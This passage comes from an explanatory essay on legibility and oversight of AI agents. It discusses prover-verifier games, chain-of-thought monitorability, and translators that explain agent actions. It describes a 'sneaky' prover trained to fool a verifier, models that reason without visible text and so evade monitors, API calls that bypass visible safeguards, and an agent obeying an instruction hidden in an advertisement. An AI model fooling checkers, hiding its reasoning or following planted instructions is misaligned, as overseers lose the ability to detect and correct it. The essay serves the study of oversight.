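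A rule could also allow the script but specify where it must stop. OpenAI's earlier guide advises developers to have the agent do as much safe work as it can, then ask for confirmation immediately before the next risky action. One confirmation can cover several well-defined risky actions, but not unclear future steps. *Tactile* similarly splits high-risk actions that affect the outside world into locating, drafting, verifying and submitting. For the party, the agent would use one script to fill the cart and a second to pay. This would take a few seconds longer but let the user check the cart before the agent pays.

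Agents can also act through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let programs exchange data with a site directly. An API call usually has a name and labelled inputs, so it is easier to read than a pair of coordinates. But it could change an order without any visible change in the browser window the overseer is watching. Lù and colleagues add that direct calls can bypass safeguards such as password prompts and two-factor authentication.

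APIs also limit what an agent can do. They typically offer far fewer actions than the page does, and often lack ordinary ones such as sorting a list of products. Sites may also refuse frequent requests. Lù and colleagues describe hybrid agents that alternate between API calls and the browser, and must return to the page whenever the API lacks an action they need. An overseer of a hybrid agent needs a record of both its API calls and its browser actions.

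Some evidence points against the third premise, because actions that name their targets can improve performance. In the ComponentBench tests, GPT-5 mini did far better when it identified targets by identifier than when it gave coordinates. Identifiers were also easier to explain, because the harness can translate them into button labels. But the stronger GPT-5.4 did slightly worse with identifiers, as the third premise would predict. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the experiment also changed what the models saw.

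OpenAI's Codex agent improved with *Tactile*, but *Tactile* still lets the agent fall back on coordinates. It adds options without removing any, so the gain is compatible with the argument from restriction. The gains for other agents are also hard to interpret. On a set of 96 tasks, Claude Code's score rose from 33.3% to 43.8%, but the higher figure takes the best result for each task from three settings, one of them without *Tactile*. An agent with three attempts at each task would probably score higher even if the added tools did nothing.

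### Prover-verifier games

Kirchner and colleagues directly measured how much performance a model loses when its output must be legible, though they studied written solutions to school mathematics problems rather than actions. They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but it wrote longer solutions, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as this training went on.

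The researchers then tried to keep the solutions checkable through a game between two models. The prover writes solutions, and a much smaller verifier estimates whether each one is correct. Let *π(x)* be the prover's solution to problem *x*, and let *v* be the verifier's score, from 0 to 1. In the ideal case, two conditions hold:

- Completeness: for every problem *x*, *π(x)* is correct and *v(x, π(x))* = 1.
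- Soundness: for every incorrect solution *z* that a similar model could write, *v(x, z)* = 0.

Training approaches these conditions in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from earlier provers.
2. The prover receives an instruction to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". It earns reward in the helpful role for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that convince it.
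3. The sneaky solutions go into the next verifier's training, so that it learns to recognise their tricks.

By the end, contractors could judge the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as the original model's, and the prover was much more accurate than that model. But it was less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference a "legibility tax", a term that one of them, Jan Leike, used in 2022. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the accuracies at about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the correctness-only model.

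This large gap of 20 points must come from how the researchers trained the model, not from the loss that the inequality describes. The problems are for children, and teachers can write a clear and correct solution to every one, so some of the best behaviour is legible and the theoretical gap is zero. The researchers suspect that using one model for both roles lowered its accuracy in the helpful role. Kim and Lee add that its accuracy may also have fallen because it couldn't reason before writing its proof.

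The results depended on the verifier's size. Training worked when the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but with a ten-thousandth it became unstable and the provers were weak. When the verifier matched the prover in size, the prover performed well but people found its solutions hard to read. An agent that writes for an equally capable AI monitor may therefore become less clear to its human overseer.

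The game also produces a sneaky prover, which developers would have to keep under control because practice at fooling a checker could plausibly make it better at fooling people. In a pilot study, contractors got worse at recognising the sneaky prover's errors as training went on, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that the study had design flaws.

### Written reasoning in newer models

Most current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025), checking this text for misbehaviour can be far more effective than checking actions and outputs alone. The purpose of requiring legible reasoning would be to preserve that advantage.

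In 2025, a rule requiring legible actions would have seemed easy to meet. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes legibility, which is whether a person can follow the written reasoning, from coverage, which is whether the reasoning contains every step the person would need to reach the answer. An AI rater scored five models on hard problems they had solved, and all five received at least 97% for legibility and at least 95% for coverage.

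Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, used a more demanding test. They gave small models the first part of a larger model's reasoning and checked whether the small models could finish the problem. If the reasoning leaves out steps that only a strong model can fill in, the small model fails. The paper defines transfer utility as the small models' average accuracy as they see more and more of the reasoning.

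Across 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 models, more accurate models tended to score lower on transfer utility, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model but ranked 11th out of 12 on transfer utility. This looks like another case of the legibility tax, but the correlation between the models' overall ranks is only about −0.17, which is weak evidence with so few models. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for transfer utility, so a model can be both accurate and legible.

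GPT-OSS-120B had scored 96.7% for coverage in the earlier study. The two results are compatible because one study measured whether a person with the user's expertise could follow the reasoning, and the other measured whether a very small model could use it. Neither study measured how well human overseers did. Length would also matter to overseers, since few people would read several thousand words to check a pizza order. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked tenth out of 12 for brevity.

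The newest models give researchers more cause for concern. OpenAI's tests found less evidence of misbehaviour in the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra than in that of earlier models, according to the model's safety documentation, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight might degrade. The institute then reported in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. OpenAI's Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Models are also getting better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when asked to.

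When a model can solve a problem only by writing out the steps, the text is part of how it gets the answer, so an overseer learns something from reading it. A model that can solve the problem without writing anything can still produce a clear explanation, probably with little loss of accuracy. A rule requiring readable reasoning might therefore limit models less as they improve, contrary to the critics' third premise in the argument from restriction, but the text would be a less reliable guide to how the models reached their decisions.

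Readable text is only one requirement for catching misbehaviour. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions that monitoring depends on, and a failure in any one of them can make monitoring fail. For instance, a weak monitor may miss a problem that the model has written in plain English.

### Acting freely and translating afterwards

If legibility reduces performance, a developer could let the agent act in whatever form works best and have a separate component explain the agent's work to the overseer. Kirchner and colleagues suggest a similar approach, in which the model reasons in any form and then writes a separate proof that its answer is correct.

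Kim and Lee built such a system for mathematics. They first trained one model, the solver, solely to get the right answers. They then trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite each solution so that a small verifier could check it, without changing the answer. The translator lost reward if it wrote a persuasive argument for a wrong answer from the solver.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
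| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The legibility tax almost disappeared, but the models were small and old, and nobody tested whether people found the translations easier to check. Kim and Lee also call a translation "faithful" if it gives the same final answer as the solver, as 99.8% did, even if it reaches that answer by a completely different argument.

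In mathematics, it hardly matters who wrote a proof or how the solver arrived at the answer, because a valid proof establishes its conclusion regardless. Kirchner and colleagues likewise distinguish legibility, which lets someone verify that a solution is correct, from explainability, which describes how the model reasoned.

An overseer often needs to know both whether an action was justified and why the agent took it. Suppose the translator writes, "I chose this restaurant because it was the cheapest that could deliver by noon." The overseer can check the prices and delivery times, but not whether they were the agent's reason. If the agent was following an instruction hidden in an advertisement, and the restaurant happened to be the cheapest, the sentence would still justify today's order, but the overseer would have no warning that the agent might follow a hidden instruction to a worse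 choice tomorrow.

Many overseers already depend on translations of this kind. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems while they run, reports that in May 2026 OpenAI provided summaries of its models' reasoning and not the reasoning itself, while Anthropic could provide summaries and left the reasoning out by default for some of its most capable models. Roytburg and colleagues excluded the leading commercial models from their study for this reason. Bengio and colleagues, citing research by Anthropic, point out that the original text may not be faithful either. A summary then adds a second layer between the overseer and whatever determined the agent's choice.

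One proposal, the Minimal Explanation Packet, would provide a summary of the plan, the tool inputs and outputs, and signs of whether the agent followed its policies. The overseer, or an auditor with more time, could then compare the summary with the record. This helps with checking claims about what the agent did, but it doesn't reveal why the agent did it.

Translating actions also raises a problem of timing. Before the pizza script runs, a translator could write, "Adds each dish on your list in the size you chose." That describes the script fairly well, but it would mislead the user if only the vegan Hawaiian were left on the menu. After the script has run, a component that reads the cart can list exactly what is in it. By then it may be too late to object, unless the agent stops while the work is still easy to undo. The agent could stop after filling the cart, before placing the order.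 For twelve emails, it could write drafts and wait before sending them.

So an agent would keep most of the benefits of code if it could use any method between these points but had to describe the result accurately at each one. The rule would apply to outcomes, which the overseer can check against the cart or the drafts. The agent would have to pause a few times, which would be a bigger disadvantage when it has to act within seconds, as in an auction.

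Requiring an agent to use only methods its overseer can follow can rule out some complicated outcomes, even when the overseer could check the result. Suppose a train is cancelled and an agent uses 14 different services to rebook 60 people on a company trip. It finds an arrangement that saves £900, but nobody can follow how. The organiser doesn't need to, because she or a simple program can check that everyone arrives by six o'clock, that nobody travels alone at night and that the total is within the budget. If the agent had to use only a method she could follow, the trip might cost £900 more without giving her any understanding she needs.

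But those checks cover only the conditions she thought of. If the agent saved the money by booking two colleagues who aren't on speaking terms into the same sleeping compartment, every check would still pass. She might have caught the problem by reviewing the agent's choices one by one, but with 60 passengers and 14 trains, she might also have stopped reading after the first few.
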